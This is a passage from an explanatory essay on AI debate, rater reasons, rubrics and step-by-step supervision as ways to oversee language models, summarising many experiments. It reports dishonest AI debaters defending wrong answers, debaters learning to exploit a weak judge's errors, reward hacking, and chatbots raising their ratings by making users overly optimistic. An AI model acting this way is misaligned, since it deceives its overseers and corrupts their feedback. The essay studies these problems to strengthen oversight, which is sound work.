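there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further turn in the debate adds another logical quantifier, "there is" or "for every". With perfect play and enough turns, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If one model answers without an opponent, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues treat this as an analogy, since people make mistakes and no model plays perfectly.

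Their own experiment used a neural network as the judge. It had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one of them arguing for a wrong digit, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. The dishonest debater could choose pixels selectively but couldn't forge them, and had to name its digit in advance. When it was allowed to change its claim during the game, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4%.

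### What an opponent can expose

An opponent could correct overweighting directly. In the paint example, a debater could point out that the guide its opponent cites doesn't contain the figure, and that the total should leave out the door. These objections are as easy to understand as the citation, and the judge can check both. If judges respond to them, an empty citation is no longer an advantage, and training on the judges' verdicts rewards a model less for adding one.

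But a debate consists entirely of statements, so a predictive feature counts only if a debater can put it into words or point to it. A decorator who just feels that a total is about right has nothing to contribute to a debate, though in ordinary RLHF that feeling could influence their choice.

Irving and colleagues raise the related worries that people routinely reason with concepts they can't formalise, and that some conclusions rest on many pieces of evidence that are each weak alone. Under the proposed rules, a debater needs to find a flaw in only one of the opponent's points. This keeps debates short, but it could let a small detail defeat a well-supported answer. One possible remedy is for debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that opponents can attack a weak point only if it is overstated.

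The obfuscated-arguments problem is a more serious version of this difficulty. In the prime-number debate, Bob could always tell which half was wrong. Suppose instead that Alice defends a false conclusion with a thousand-step argument, and neither debater can find the faulty step. Bob may have good grounds for doubting the conclusion, and his doubt is predictive, but Alice wins because the debate requires him to say which step is wrong.

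In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to reduce this problem. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true, and doesn't have to name a false one. The prover must then challenge one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. In the example, Bob could give every step a 99.9% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that all thousand steps are right is about 37%, and Alice can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

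Bob's doubt can therefore count even if he has no specific objection. But a true conclusion may fail too if the only argument for it is equally fragile. The theoretical guarantee for true answers covers only arguments whose conclusions don't depend on small errors in the estimates.

### Arguments without replies

An early test with human judges found no benefit from arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used long passages from QuALITY, the dataset Wen and colleagues later used for their training experiment. Fourteen experienced writers read the passages and argued for answers the researchers had assigned, some right and some wrong. They wrote up to 500 characters per answer, picked one to three extracts from the passage, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

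The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. Depending on the condition, they had the whole passage alone, the passage and the extracts, or the passage, the extracts and the arguments. Judges were least accurate with the passage alone and most accurate with the extracts but no arguments. In a later survey, those who said they had read the extracts had been more accurate than those who hadn't. Reading the arguments made no such difference, and a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments.

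One question asked what showed that a space pilot was humble. The right answer was that he hadn't expected people in a fashionable bar to treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that the pilot didn't care about symbols of prestige, which sounds like humility. The writers worked independently, so nobody replied that this was beside the point.

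Parrish and colleagues suggest that debate may help only when the two sides answer each other. However, a second study the same year gave each side two turns and also found no significant improvement, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. The time limit may also have mattered, although pilot results barely changed between limits of 60 and 120 seconds.

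Preliminary results with model judges support the idea that a second, independent solution can't reliably replace a critic who checks the first. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), models defended their solutions to programming problems. Adding a second model that defended its own solution, without seeing the first, did not detectably help the larger judge and made the smaller one less accurate.

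### Debaters who answer each other

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success with people. It also used QuALITY questions, but the judge never saw the story. Nineteen people at New York University, twelve of them undergraduates on its debating team, served as both debaters and judges. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so judges knew they were genuine. Judges could ask questions and chose when to end the debate.

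Each judge received a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Someone who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Someone who was 90% sure of the right answer after continuing twice would score about −0.25. The formula rewards judges for reporting their real confidence and for stopping when another round would add little.

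The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time. They describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, since the judge hears only from an unchallenged expert who is sometimes deliberately misleading. Consultants had twice as much space per turn as each debater, so the judge could receive the same amount of text per round in both formats.

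| Experts | Method | Judges' accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 84% | 2.7 |
| People | Consultancy | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 80% | 4.2 |

With human experts, debate did significantly better than consultancy, though only just (p = 0.04). Seeing more evidence can't explain the judges' better results, because consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters combined. Consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get important evidence from a dishonest consultant that an opponent could have quoted in a debate.

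Michael and colleagues also sorted the roughly two dozen mistaken verdicts in human debates by cause, and a verdict could have more than one. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In 38% the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 29% the dishonest debater had played on a false intuition. Superficial behaviour decided the verdict in 13%, and rhetoric or style persuaded the judge in 8%. These last two percentages represent only two or three debates each, but style seems to have been a minor source of error when both sides had skilled debaters.

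The GPT-4 results are harder to interpret. The model often repeated itself, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for people. It also defended wrong answers so poorly that judges were more accurate when a GPT-4 consultant was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%). Current models can probably argue much better for either side. The experiment also wasn't perfectly controlled, since the researchers added consultancy and the GPT-4 debaters several months after data collection began.

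### More persuasive debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that better debaters made judges more accurate, the opposite of what we would expect if judges responded mainly to empty reasons. The AI debaters could read a QuALITY story that the judge couldn't see. The researchers ranked them by Elo rating, the system used in chess, according to how often each won debates in front of a model judge. Human judges were less accurate when they judged debates between two models with much lower ratings, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, summarise the overall pattern as both human and model judges becoming more accurate as the debaters got stronger.

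Wen and colleagues later found that training a single model to win approval made people worse at spotting wrong answers. This is compatible with the debate result, because a more persuasive single model makes whichever answer it gives more convincing. In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, and the side with the right answer may benefit more because the story contains better evidence for it.

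However, the comparison doesn't isolate persuasiveness. A model that wins more debates is probably also better at finding the passage that settles the question, so judges may have become more accurate because stronger debaters found better evidence, not because they argued more convincingly. The researchers also needed new questions for each experiment, since nobody could judge the same question twice.

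### Judges who start with an opinion

Readers often already have opinions about scientific or political claims, but rarely about a science-fiction story they haven't read. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on contested factual claims with judges who held mainstream or sceptical views. After AI debates, people were right 70.1% of the time. Model judges without special instructions did about as well, and model judges given human-like personas did significantly better.

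*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measured each judge's opinion before and after a debate. The claims concerned ten unfamiliar developments in science and technology. One debate was about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing supersonic market or only funded exploratory research. People who believe that supersonic airliners never existed would tend to choose the second answer. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 pointed to Concorde's commercial flights, while another argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Each copy made three statements of up to 100 words, and judges weren't allowed to look anything up.

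Among the 92 people who read a debate and then judged the same claim again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate group had more room to improve because it started below chance. The gap between the groups' final accuracies could easily be random variation.

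The changes of mind are better evidence for debate. Of the people who started with the wrong answer, 35% switched after a debate, compared with 11% of those who started with the right one. After consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%, so a lone consultant was about as likely to talk people out of a right answer as out of a wrong one. Even after a debate, though, people who began with a false general belief about the topic were right only 44% of the time.

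Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges as one remedy for bias. When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of three people by majority vote, accuracy reached 62.5%, little better than the 61.3% that individual judges achieved across the two main debate experiments. Discussion among judges raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

### Information gaps, quotations and turns

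The human studies with clear baselines differ in what judges could check and in whether debaters could respond to each other.

| Questions | What judges could check | Exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long passages, 2022 | The passage, for 90 seconds | One argument per side | No gain from arguments |
| Science-fiction stories, 2023 | Verified quotations | 2.7 rounds on average | 84%, against 74% with a consultant |
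| Scientific claims, 2026 | Nothing | Three statements per side | 57.6%, up from 41.3% before the debate |

Debate has more to contribute when the debaters have information the judge lacks. In 2022, judges had the passage and could click on an extract to find it in context, so the arguments added little to what they could already see. In 2023, judges knew only what the experts told them about the story. Carro and colleagues cite similar findings with model judges by Kenton and others, in which debate did not consistently improve on a judge answering alone unless the debaters had information the judge lacked.

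Quotations matter because a debater can't invent them. They are easy to state and also predictive, since they often settle the question. A judge with only the debaters' word for what happened has less evidence. This probably helps explain why people judging scientific claims improved but remained far less accurate than those judging stories.

More turns give an opponent time to expose a selective quotation. In a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after one round. But the failure of the two-turn study suggests turns alone aren't enough. The 2023 judges also had more practice than crowdworkers, and the best two made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them. No study varied these conditions one at a time.

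Debate therefore did best where somebody could show the judge the decisive evidence, which is easy to do for questions about a written story. We can learn less from these results about cases like the decorator's, where the best evidence is an impression nobody can explain.

### Giving one side a rhetorical advantage

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether presentation could change verdicts when the underlying story stayed the same. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side described the case, argued for its accusation and then gave a rebuttal.

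The researchers made one ordinary debate per story, then produced versions in which one side used one of four tactics:

- anchoring, which organised the later arguments around facts from the opening
- fallacies, such as a false dilemma or a misrepresentation of the other side
- jargon, which made the argument sound technical or legalistic
- extra length

They applied each tactic to the side accusing the culprit in some versions and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in others, for a total of 68 debates. Each of 369 people read one debate, without seeing the original story, and earned a bonus if they identified the culprit.

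The tactics moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an otherwise evenly matched debate, the side using a tactic would therefore win about 59% of the time. Estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone, and the differences between them could be due to chance. The length result is consistent with the preference for longer answers in ordinary votes, but the longer version also contained an extra supporting reason, so people may have been responding partly to content.

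The researchers first tested each debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the side using the tactic and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated another version. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to tactics that had passed this test, not to rhetoric in general. The researchers also told the debaters which tactics to use, so the experiment can't show whether training would lead models to discover them.

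A more basic limitation is that the opponent couldn't respond to the tactics, because the researchers rewrote one side's arguments and left the other side's unchanged. If one debater introduced a false dilemma, the other gave the same rebuttal as before and never pointed it out. The experiment shows that judges are sensitive to presentation even when they read both sides, but it leaves out the opponent's corrections, which are supposed to make debate work.

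The tactics also had little effect on overall accuracy. People were right about 51% of the time in the ordinary debates and about 52% in the altered ones, because the tactics helped the true accusation as often as the false one. If both debaters learned the same tactics, much of the advantage might cancel out. Accuracy would fall if the debater with the weaker case relied on the tactics more, which is plausible because the other debater has better evidence.

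Only 30% of those who read an altered debate identified the side using the tactic, and 11% identified the tactic itself. Those who identified the side chose it less often (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. Readers answered the questions about the tactic after giving their verdict, so some may have regarded the side they had rejected as the biased one.

Speaking first seemed to help a side more than any tactic did, but with only four stories, the effect of speaking order can't be separated from the difficulty of the story. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the ordinary debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues kept the same speaking order in every version of a story, and the side accusing the culprit went first in the two stories that people found easiest.

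### Pockets and heel marks

Many of the judges wrote down why they chose a side, and the researchers sorted 242 of these explanations by the kind of evidence they mentioned. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

Most of this difference comes from one story, about the theft of a diamond necklace during a party. The thief is Fiona, a guest whose pointed heels leave dents in thick carpet. Judges who cited physical evidence, such as the heel marks, were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for those who gave other reasons. Many in the second group argued that another guest, a retired colonel, could have hidden the necklace in the large pockets of his baggy suit.

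Both clues are easy to state, so people were choosing between two simple reasons, not ignoring evidence they couldn't put into words. Large pockets show only that the colonel had an opportunity, whereas heel marks can show where somebody walked. An opponent who explained that difference might have helped them.

The pattern doesn't hold for every story. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence were right 63% of the time, compared with 76% for those who didn't. In the two hardest stories, hardly any judges mentioned physical evidence. Telling judges to look for it might help only when the story contains a decisive physical clue. It also might not protect them from rhetoric, since judges who relied on physical evidence still chose the side using a tactic 69% of the time.

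### Persuading the audience or the opponent

If people reward debaters for sounding persuasive, their favourites may not be the debaters who defeat their opponents. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared people's favourites with the debaters who defeated their opponents. Thirteen computer science students and nine AI systems took part in 192 debates about British government policy on healthcare, immigration and welfare. The systems were versions of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Some wrote their replies directly, while others used several cooperating agents or retrieved arguments from a database.

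The researchers ranked the debaters in two ways, both using the Bradley-Terry formula. The "logical" ranking came from wins and losses under formal rules, in which a debater lost by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing their own. For the "subjective" ranking, 3,234 people compared short excerpts from different debates and chose the more persuasive speaker.

All nine AI systems ranked above every student for perceived persuasiveness. In the logical ranking, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. The two systems people found most persuasive, GPT-4o and Grok 3 with cooperating agents and retrieval, ranked only 13th and 14th there, while the student people found least persuasive ranked tenth. Retrieval and cooperating agents generally made the systems sound more persuasive but did not reliably help them win.

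This suggests that an audience and an opponent respond to different things, but it doesn't show that the audience preferred worse reasoning. The political topic had no known right answer. Each AI debater also decided for itself whether it had conceded, so a model that concedes too readily would rank low even if its arguments were sound. The researchers did no significance tests, and with 22 debaters, a few different results could change the rankings considerably. The people comparing excerpts also saw only four consecutive turns and often disagreed with each other.

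### Training models to debate

Researchers chose or assigned the answers being argued for in all the human studies except the formal debates on British policy. In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may both give the same one. Training is supposed to teach them to choose true answers because those are easier to defend. An experiment with assigned answers can measure how well judges identify the truth, but it can't show which answers a model would learn to give.

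Most experiments that train debaters use models as judges. Arnesen, Rein and Michael improved judges' accuracy by training a model to win debates against copies of itself. Carro and colleagues describe two experiments from 2026. In one, training debaters with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors. In the other, debate training led to less reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the intended task) than ordinary training on a model's feedback.

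There is much less evidence on training with human judges. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions a 2024 project by Rein that applied RLHF to models debating about code before judges with no programming experience, with mostly negative results. Such judges may lack the minimum ability that debate requires, since pointing out a faulty line in a program helps only if the judge can understand why it is wrong.

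## Asking raters for reasons, rubrics and step-by-step checks

Debaters supply the reasons in a debate, but developers can also ask raters for theirs. There is a strong case for doing so, even if people overweight whatever is easy to say, because a written reason gives colleagues something to check that an unexplained click does not. If a rater writes "it links to a source for the figure", a colleague can open the link to check. If the figure isn't there, the colleague can dispute the choice, and the developer can teach every rater to look for the figure as well as the link.

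Reasons can also help a reward model identify why a rater made a choice. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted smaller classes, and wouldn't consider that the student might have chosen Brown because it comes first in the alphabet. A standard Bradley-Terry model fitted to the choice alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Most comparisons have the same problem, because two long answers can differ in hundreds of ways.

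The jam and basketball studies raise the opposite worry, that people choose worse when they have to list reasons. Asking raters for reasons might therefore make their choices worse while giving the developer useful extra data. In most trials every rater gave reasons, so those trials measure only the value of the extra data.

### Whether a stated reason explains the choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers. After each choice, a second page showed the answer they had picked and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the page showed the other answer instead. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a reasonable account of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the rejected answer instead, they praised it as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

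Some justifications still matched the original choice, so a few people may have remembered their reasons without noticing the swap. The page also never showed both answers together, which made swaps harder to spot. Real rating platforms don't swap answers, so the experiment doesn't show that recorded choices are wrong. But people can evidently come up with a reason for whichever answer they are shown, so a reason written after a choice may not be what caused the choice.

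Prompting annotators before they judge a text can change the basis of their judgement. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), researchers prompted some annotators to draw on their own experience, and both these annotators and a control group wrote rationales. The prompted annotators more often cited their own position, such as a personal episode or membership of a group. They weren't more tentative, as about 71% of their rationales committed to a single reading of the text, compared with 64% of the control group's. Annotators reached different readings with equal confidence.

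Extra disagreement of this kind may do more harm than it would if rating errors simply averaged out. Wu also flipped labels at random in Anthropic's preference data and trained reward models on them. Flipping half the labels removed all information about quality, but the correlation between the reward model's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A reward model trained on unreliable choices may therefore favour long answers even if the raters don't.

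### Training on reasons as well as choices

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected reasons for choices between routes in a simulation where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. For each of 350 pairs of routes, a person chose the one they preferred and ticked their reasons from a list, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The researchers trained one reward model to predict only the choices and another to predict the reasons too. In other versions they added regularisation, which penalised large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one moment to the next.

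They then trained the robot on the ordinary task reward combined with the learned reward, giving the learned reward a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Three annotators compared the resulting routes without knowing which version produced them.

| Reward model | Approval, weight 0.1 | Approval, weight 0.2 | Reached the goal, weight 0.1 | Reached the goal, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 33.1% | 23.1% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
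| Choices and reasons | 65.4% | 66.6% | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| Choices, regularised | 68.3% | 81.8% | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Choices and reasons, regularised | 67.2% | 80.0% | 78.3% | 73.3% |

Reasons roughly doubled approval at the lower weight and nearly tripled it at the higher one, but regularising the reward model without them raised approval as much or more. Adding reasons to the regularised model made no further difference. The model trained only on choices had about 315 comparisons to learn from and was probably erratic, so almost anything that steadied it might have helped. The researchers could have tested whether the content of the reasons mattered by shuffling them between comparisons and checking whether approval rose just as much.

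*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) relies much more heavily on reasons. Its method learns which mushrooms a person prefers, using mushrooms with six features, such as colour, smell and weight. The person picks the better of two mushrooms, compares them on each feature and describes which features mattered. The method assumes that any feature the person didn't mention was irrelevant. It swaps the unmentioned features between the two mushrooms and adds the new pair to the training data with the same winner.

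A study of 36 people assigned 12 to each of three ways of asking. Reward models trained on all this information became accurate after fewer comparisons than those trained on choices alone, and the advantage was larger when few features mattered. The people who wrote descriptions didn't take significantly longer than those who only chose. However, participants were applying a scoring rule the researchers had given them rather than expressing their own tastes, so everything that mattered was already in words.

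With real preferences, treating unmentioned features as irrelevant could cause the overweighting that a developer wants to avoid. Suppose a rater prefers an answer about paint with a citation and sound arithmetic to one with neither, but mentions only the citation. The method would add a comparison in which a cited answer with bad arithmetic beats an uncited answer with good arithmetic, although no rater made that choice. In the two-feature model, this would push the weight on sound working towards zero. At a correlation of −0.5, cutting that weight from 0.2 to zero increases the fall in quality from 0.12/β to 0.3/β. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that swapping features may be difficult in text, so developers of language models would also have trouble applying the method in this form.

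### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models are language models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Developers usually train them to match the human choice, without grading the critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works less well than rewarding right answers in mathematics. A model that reasons badly can still match the human choice half the time by guessing, but it will rarely reach the right answer to a hard mathematics problem.

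Researchers compared models' critiques with those that people had written for HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, and counted a model's critique as flawed if it didn't resemble the human one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same answer as the human rater, its critique was still flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a seven-billion-parameter open model. In one example, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The model correctly picks the first but praises its structure and calls both factually correct, while the human critic had rejected the second for historical inaccuracies. Some of the critiques counted as flawed may have contained a good reason that the person hadn't mentioned.

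In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem in more detail. They used GPT-5 to split each HelpSteer3 rater's explanation into separate points, then had 19 language models choose between the same answers and list five reasons. Another model matched the two lists, counting each listed reason towards only one human point. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human points.

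One task asked for advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert noted, among other things, that one response left out the name and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3 counted the characters and found both faults. The smaller o3-mini chose the same response as the expert, but its reasons were that the response used emojis and said its advertisements were under 100 characters. That statement and the actual length are both easy to cite as reasons, but only the actual length shows whether the response followed the instruction.

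Training on choices alone made this worse. The share of human points that a 30-billion-parameter model recovered fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. It also gave more reasons that concerned only style. The researchers then trained another copy with the reward

reward = agreement with human reasons × agreement with human choice

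so that it earned nothing for a right choice with no matching reasons. This copy recovered 37% of the human points and almost never gave one-sided praise. Its score on JudgeBench, a test of judgement on difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, was 82.0%, compared with 75.7% for the copy trained only on choices. A smaller model improved from 70.0% to 79.1%.

This is the best evidence that stated reasons can make a reward model more accurate. When trained on the choices alone, the model learned to rely on superficial reasons, although many of the people who made those choices had given concrete ones. But the result applies to a selected set of reasons, because GPT-5 had removed generic and subjective remarks from the explanations. A rater's vague sense that an answer was wrong would have been left out. The reward for reasons also depends only on those the model lists, which may not be the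 ones that decide its verdict. When the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the model gave verdicts that contradicted the reasons it had listed.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also cites the view that raters judge more carefully when they have to explain their choices. Neither study tests that view, because all the HelpSteer3 raters whose choices they used wrote explanations.

### Showing people the reasons a model has inferred

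A developer can also infer reasons from a rater's choices and ask the rater to correct them. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this in two experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. A language model first listed reasons for choosing one option or the other, then condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth or humour for films. Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, one group saw three inferred preferences and could confirm or remove them, while a second group could change them on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". A third group only made choices.

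The researchers fitted two preference models to each person in the first two groups, one using only the choices and one also using the corrections. They tested both models on choices not used in the fitting and asked people which model's summary of their preferences they liked better.

| Task and type of correction | Change in accuracy from using corrections | Average preference for the corrected summary |
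|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, confirm or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films, confirm or remove | −0.7 points | +1.07 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

Corrections usually helped, especially when the model had seen few choices. But in the films experiment, people clearly preferred summaries based on confirming and removing inferences, although those corrections didn't improve accuracy. A summary can evidently seem right to the person it describes without predicting their choices any better.

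In the group that only made choices, limiting the preference model to the ten named dimensions did not seem to reduce its accuracy. This model predicted choices 7 to 8 points better than one limited to ten random dimensions, and at least as well as one limited to the ten dimensions that captured the most variation between options. The result may not hold with more data, because a simple description is easier to learn than a subtle one from only 20 choices per person. Spangher and colleagues, by contrast, used hundreds of millions of judgements when they found that written criteria fell short.

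### Changing the question or the rater's beliefs

Developers might be able to change the weights raters use without collecting any reasons. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple delivery game. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People compared two short clips of the vehicle. One clip might show it earning more points by collecting coins, while the other shows it making better decisions by heading for the destination, though it doesn't arrive before the clip ends.

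Some people saw the question "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes shifted choices significantly towards the clip with more points. The question about decisions had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Teaching people to calculate either standard had a significant effect. When people then judged a different game, the training on counting points still had an effect but the training on decisions did not, perhaps because that harder calculation had tired them.

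These experiments had only nine or ten people per group. The significance tests compared individual choices, about 50 per person, so one or two unusual people could have strongly affected the results. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to encourage one standard instead shifted choices significantly towards another. A developer would therefore need to test a new question before relying on it.

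For language models, the obvious change would be to ask raters which answer is more likely to be correct instead of which is better. Raters could then give less weight to layout and tone if they had been treating "better" as partly a matter of taste. The change would help less if they were using layout and tone to guess at correctness. People playing the delivery game knew how many points everything was worth, but a rater comparing two medication dosages may have no way to tell which is right.

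Raters' beliefs about a model can matter too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. A rater who overestimates how well the car drives might reward the cliff road, and so train the car to take a route where it could drive off the edge.

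To test whether such beliefs affect choices, the researchers showed some people a video of a self-driving car behaving safely and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. People who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited, and included only the choices they made with extreme confidence.

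Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative samples of a model's current behaviour. This might also reduce overweighting, since a rater who has just seen a model invent several sources has less reason to be impressed when it cites another. However, participants in these experiments did not rate text, and a selective sample could mislead raters as easily as inform them.

### Who sets the weights in a rubric

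A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. A person or a language model marks which criteria an answer meets, and the total can serve as the reward in training:

reward = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …

Each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each a is the number of points the criterion is worth. A rubric for the paint question might give five points for a total that leaves out the door and one point for a source that contains the figure cited. Those are the correct relative weights in the two-feature example.

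Rubrics can also record how much better one answer is than another, which a choice can't. In the earlier backtracking example, training on choices favoured direct answers even though they got 30 more questions wrong. Under a rubric with ten points for a correct answer and one for directness, backtracking would score 900 points and direct answers 700, so training on the totals would favour backtracking. This works only if whoever applies the rubric can tell which answers are correct.

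The main drawback is that a rubric gives no weight to anything its author left out. A decorator's feeling that a total is about right can affect which answer they choose, but it earns no points if the rubric doesn't mention it. The loss probably depends on the subject, since Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria missed more in humour and creative writing than in law and mathematics. Omissions can also be useful. The PRISM participants did not list length among their priorities, so a rubric based on those priorities would not reward it, while a reward model trained on their ratings might.

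Even a well-chosen criterion can fail if the person or model applying it doesn't check whether the response actually meets it. A model like o3-mini might award points for obeying the length limit because the response claims to have obeyed it. A rater applying "supports its claims with sources" could reward irrelevant links if nobody opens them. Separate criteria also don't guarantee separate judgements, as Hosking and colleagues found with their crowdworkers.

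Whether a rubric corrects overweighting therefore depends largely on how the developer sets its points. If the developer asks raters what matters to them, or fits the points to their choices, the rubric will build their overweighting into the reward. People could at least see that citations, for example, earned five points, and object. Fitting the points to outcomes is safer. The composite that Karvetski and colleagues used to score forecasts was in effect a rubric of this kind, and in the tournament it predicted the accuracy of single forecasts better than readers' ratings did. People could easily have described extreme confidence as a fault, but the outcomes were needed to determine how much it should count.

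Recent results suggest that general written principles can work about as well as reasons for individual choices. Wang, Liu and colleagues compare their 30-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter model that identifies the principles relevant to a question before judging the answers. Their model scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, and the other scored 81.4%. The comparison is rough because the two models had different training data. Principles are also cheaper to collect because a developer can reuse them.

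### Marking each step

Step-by-step supervision, or process supervision, applies a similar idea to the steps of a solution. People or models mark each step as right or wrong, and a process reward model learns to predict those marks. A solution that reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel out would get full marks for its answer but not for its steps.

Step-by-step checking directs the rater's attention to reasons that are both easy to state and predictive. "This line should subtract the door" is easy to state and bears directly on whether the total is right. The rater also doesn't have to weigh a citation against an arithmetic error, because they only judge whether each step is correct. As in prover-verifier training, this rewards the model for writing steps that the checker can follow.

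But the way a developer combines the marks can penalise long reasoning. Suppose a checker judges each step correctly 98% of the time, and a solution passes only if every step passes. A sound five-step solution then passes 90% of the time, and a sound 20-step solution 67%. A model trained on this reward could learn to leave out steps, including useful checks. Backtracking is also penalised, because a mistake the model later corrects still counts as a wrong step unless the developer tells the checker to credit the correction. Averaging the marks would treat long solutions more fairly, but then 19 sound steps could outweigh the one error that makes the answer wrong.

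Checkers can also report errors that aren't there. Wang, Liu and colleagues note that DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system for mathematical reasoning, uses a second checker to penalise the first for doing this. The penalty keeps easily stated criticisms from earning credit just because they sound specific. This approach is harder to use outside mathematics, where people may disagree about whether a step in an argument is valid.

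Marking steps also assumes that the written steps affect the answer. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, some models' answers were in effect fixed before the models wrote their reasoning. Rewarding such a model for better steps might improve its explanations without changing how it produces answers.

### Feedback after the consequences

The remedy aimed most directly at predictive features is to ask for feedback after the rater has seen how an answer turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that feedback given straight after a conversation depends on the rater's forecast of what will happen next. A chatbot can raise its rating by making that forecast too optimistic. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, removes much of this incentive in three steps:

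1. A real or simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
2. A language model simulates the result of that decision, such as whether the television has the features the user wanted.
3. The rater sees the simulated result and then judges the conversation.

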